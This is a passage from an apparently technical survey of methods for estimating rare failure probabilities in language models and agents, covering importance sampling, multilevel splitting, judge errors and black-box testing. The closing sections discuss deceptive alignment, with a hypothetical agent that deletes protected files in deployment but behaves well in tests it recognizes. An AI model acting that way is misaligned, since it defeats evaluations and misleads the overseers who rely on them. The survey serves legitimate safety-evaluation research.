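| Splitting on activations | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |
| Best constant guess | factor of 14 | not given | not given |

Without calibration, the samplers fall from first place to last. Parulekar and Liu's own method, the latest addition to the comparison, applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations. It beats extrapolation when the scoring penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but loses when the scoring penalizes underestimates more, because extrapolation tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful in a safety audit, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

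Without calibration, every method did worse on average than a constant guess of 10⁻⁷. Every target lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so this guess is wrong by at most a factor of 100, and its penalty with α = 1.5 never exceeds 16.2. The lowest average penalty for any method on any of the three models was 17.3. However, a real analyst would not know the range in advance and so could not rely on this guess.

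The reference probabilities are also uncertain. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a target with probability 10⁻⁹ had only about four hits among the 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative error of 48%. When they removed the targets with the fewest hits, their method no longer beat extrapolation consistently on the symmetric score. The method also took 300 to 400 times as long per target as extrapolation, and it can count activations that no text would produce.

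Both papers study random strings and single tokens. Wu and Hilton call this setup unrealistic because a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out.

### Random answers to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, object that most safety evaluations vary the prompt but sample only one or a few answers to each. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight chat models and had another model, the *judge*, score each answer for harm. For one version of Llama, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer at temperature zero, while 74% produced at least one among 10,000 randomly sampled answers. For Olmo, the most resistant model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

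Generating ten thousand answers to each request takes a lot of computation, so the team used importance sampling. The proposal is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Both models assign an exact probability to every token, so the weight of an answer is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the altered copy's.

The proposal's three settings are the strength of the alteration, the share of the original model mixed into each token's probabilities, and the number of tokens after which only the original is used. After that point p and q are equal, so if the first 20 tokens of a 300-token answer come from the altered copy, the answer's weight has 20 factors instead of 300.

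Mixing token by token guarantees coverage but, like mixing at each time step of a driving run, doesn't put a useful limit on the weights. A useful limit would require mixing whole answers.

The team chose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method:

1. Generate pilot answers, each with randomly chosen settings.
2. Have the judge mark the harmful ones, and weight them back to the original model.
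3. For each combination of settings on a grid, compute the weighted log-probability of the harmful answers.
4. Use the combination with the highest total.

There are no intermediate thresholds because the altered copies already produce enough harmful answers. The search used 10% of the requests to select one proposal for all 313, and that proposal may work poorly for some of them.

For most requests, 1,000 weighted answers gave an estimate close to that from 10,000 plain ones. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The evidence is weakest for probabilities that small. If μ is 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 plain answers contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time, so they can't confirm the estimate to better than its order of magnitude.

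They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. They concluded that the estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk in deployment, and fit a statistical model of extreme values across requests to predict the risk of new ones.

### Sampling whole texts without token weights

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied a method from statistical physics to an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They asked how often the model writes a story that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability formula, and how often it writes one with an unusually high or low probability.

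For a text y with score φ(y), the proposal is the exponential tilt p(y) exp(−λφ(y)), rescaled. The sampler reaches it by editing:

1. Start from an ordinary story and cut it at a random point.
2. Generate a new ending from there.
3. Accept or reject the new story by a rule that favours the rare scores.
4. Repeat many times for several values of λ, and pool all the stories.

The pooled weight depends only on the score φ(y) and one unknown constant for each λ, because p(y) cancels. The analyst estimates these constants from the pooled sample. Since the weight has no product over tokens, long texts do not by themselves make it unstable. The difficulty is instead in the editing, because successive stories resemble each other and the chain may never reach some kinds of failure.

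Dorman and colleagues call the single-token problem of Wu and Hilton a limited setting. They say that applying their own approach to commercial models would require wide collaboration among experts. Parulekar and Liu point out that it has to generate full texts repeatedly.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of the rarest events over a model's own outputs for which the answers have been checked. The proposal is again a copy of the model, but here training changes the copy's network parameters. Training rewards the copy for moving toward failure, as measured by a smooth stand-in for the event, and penalizes it when its token probabilities move away from the original's. The algorithm strengthens or relaxes the penalty according to the effective sample size.

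The team tested more than 300 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, they report that the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, even after counting the computation used for training. This gain is larger than the factor of 10 to 20 near 10⁻⁴, but these events are also at least a thousand times rarer, and gains normally grow with rarity.

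The estimates were only modestly precise. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were, on average, within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, or a factor of 16 in either direction. If the estimate was 10⁻⁸, the true probability could easily be anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. A developer could use that estimate to rule out a rate of 10⁻⁵ but not to tell whether an update had halved the rate.

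Yang and colleagues chose this measure of error because a few huge errors can dominate the usual mean squared error, and a limited number of repetitions may miss those errors. But the measure ignores the worst 5% of estimates. The effective sample size that controls the training cannot be used to detect a kind of failure that the copy never produces.

Yang and colleagues criticize all three earlier lines of work. Wu and Hilton's reference values rest on very few hits. Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build and tune the proposal, which are hard to get when failures are rare, and they rely on a model to label them. Dorman and colleagues have no independent check on the rarest scores. When Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, ran Dorman and colleagues' method themselves, it found no examples of events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute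 this to the method's small edits, which rarely cross from one isolated group of failures to another.

The events studied in the paper had to be simple enough to check, and the need to repeat hundreds of estimates limited the size of the models. Although the paper is motivated by the risk of an agent deleting a database or leaking data, its results are about properties of generated text.

### Commercial models without access to probabilities

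An outside tester of a commercial model often sees only the answers. Without token probabilities, the tester can't compute p(x) and so can't weight the answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) put the randomness into the prompt instead. A fixed formula, based on the vocabulary of a second, open model, turns a short list of normally distributed random numbers into a prompt. The tested model then answers at temperature zero.

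The failures are very long answers and very repetitive ones. Length and repetition vary by degree, so the team could use multilevel splitting to estimate the probabilities of these failures with as few as 200 answers. They tested ten open models on both, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on length. One could also apply importance sampling to the random numbers used to generate the answers, as is done with the noise that drives a traffic-scenario generator.

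The prompts differ from those people type, however. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The results also varied considerably with the open model used in the formula. Eshra and colleagues criticise other methods for fixing the prompt, restricting the event to specific features of the output, or requiring access to the model's internals.

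### Is there a nominal distribution, and can anyone compute it?

For answers to one prompt, the analyst knows p more exactly than with any traffic model, because the language model that generates the text also computes each token's probability. The analyst still has to compute p with the deployed settings. Many services exclude unlikely tokens before sampling each one, and if the analyst omits that step, the estimate includes failures that the service can never produce.

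Nobody has a formula for the probability that a given prompt appears in real use. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the prompt distribution with a separate generative model, which would make the importance weights computable. The estimate would then be a failure rate for that model's prompts, which may differ from those of real users. Recorded conversations are closer to real use, but a sample of 100,000 will usually miss a failure that depends on a one-in-a-million prompt.

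Likelihoods also have to be accurate. Suppose the software that generates the text and the software that scores it differ by 0.001 in each token's log probability, always in the same direction. Over 1,000 tokens, this error changes the weight by a factor of about 2.7. Even exact weights become unstable over long answers, just as they do over long driving runs.

Agents make this problem worse because their runs are long. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file system or a web browser, and reading the results. A run with 50 steps of 400 tokens has 20,000 tokens, plus any hidden reasoning. The tools' replies cancel from the weight if their probabilities are the same under p and q, as the driving controller's actions did, but the agent's own tokens do not. The most promising remedy, which worked for traffic, is to alter behaviour only at the few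 moments that matter, such as the choice between deleting and archiving a file.

### Is there a graded performance function?

The cross-entropy method requires a way to measure how close each safe run came to failure. Time to collision works for a car, but an agent failure such as "deleted important data" is either true or false, and most safe runs look equally safe.

Yang and colleagues explain why a good score is hard to construct. The ideal score is the probability that the failure will eventually happen given the text so far, which is the function h from the section on good proposals. Computing h means summing over every possible continuation, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of only ten tokens. Training a network to predict h is no easier, because only one in 1/μ ordinary runs fails.

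A judge's score is a poor substitute if it has few levels. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives only five values. If 99.9% of answers receive the lowest value, the cross-entropy method stalls, as it did in the earlier example with flat regions. Developers with access to the model can use a finer-grained score, such as the probability the model assigns to the first words of a harmful answer. This works only if failures usually begin with those words.

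### When the judge makes mistakes

A program can check whether a token appears, but deciding whether an answer is harmful usually requires a judge. Importance sampling then estimates the probability that the judge reports a failure. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. The judge then reports a failure with probability of about 0.001, and 99.9% of those reports are false alarms.

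A weighted estimate can hide the judge's false alarms. Suppose 95% of the proposal's answers are real failures and 5% are ordinary answers from the original model, each with a weight of about 20. In 1,000 draws there are about 50 ordinary answers, so 95% of experiments contain no false alarm and give an estimate near 10⁻⁶. In the other 5%, one false alarm adds 20/1,000, which raises the estimate to about 0.02. The average over all experiments is 0.001, which is the correct expected value for this judge. Most analysts would get the right answer only because their sample happened to contain none of the judge's errors.

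False alarms on near misses inflate the estimate more consistently than other false alarms, because the proposal produces many near misses. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, near misses have a nominal probability of 10⁻⁴, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them, these false alarms add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimate. Nearly every experiment then gives an estimate six times the true value.

People can correct much of the judge's error by reading the answers it flags. If they read 200, chosen with probability proportional to their weights, and confirm 120, about 60% of the estimate comes from real failures, give or take 7 percentage points. Missed failures are harder to find because they are mixed in with millions of other answers the judge labeled safe. Reviewers should at least read a sample of the answers that scored just below the failure threshold.

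Judge errors also affect the finding that repeated sampling reveals harmful answers to most requests. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests with only safe answers would have at least one flagged answer among 10,000 samples. Olmo had flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests, so the judge's average false-alarm rate on its answers was at most roughly 2 in 100,000, if the rate was similar across requests. For Llama, which had flagged answers to 74% of requests, the same rate would explain less than a quarter of that figure. The agreement between weighted and plain estimates is not evidence against such errors, because the same judge labelled both.

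### Does the test resemble deployment?

A chat model needs no simulator, because the deployed model can be tested directly. An agent also needs tools to act with, and these have to be simulated when a real action, such as deleting data from a live database, would do harm. The behavior of the simulated tools then becomes part of the nominal distribution. Suppose a failure requires two tool errors in a row, and errors are independent. If the simulated tools fail in 1% of calls and the real ones in 3%, the estimated probability is one-ninth of the true value. The analyst can correct this by changing p in the weights, but only if the tool errors are among the random inputs and the real error rate has been measured.

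The estimate also requires the system to behave the same way in tests as in deployment. Wu and Hilton discuss *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model looks for signs of whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Suppose an agent deletes protected files once in 100,000 real tasks but never in a task it recognizes as a test, and it recognizes nine tests in ten. The estimate will be 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true rate. Sampling from an altered copy of the model doesn't fix this, even if the copy deletes files in every test, because each run is weighted in proportion to the original model's probability of doing the same thing in that test. The weighted estimate therefore still measures the original model's behaviour in tests rather than in deployment.

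One response is to make the prompts so varied that every possible deployment input has some small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. An importance sampler would still have to find the inputs that trigger the behaviour. Their extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search finds an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

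Realistic conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often behaviours occur in deployment-like conversations, but it samples directly and becomes imprecise when the behaviours are sufficiently rare. Importance sampling over the model's answers could extend such a test to rarer failures. This requires the model's token probabilities, which an outside evaluator would have to get from the developer.
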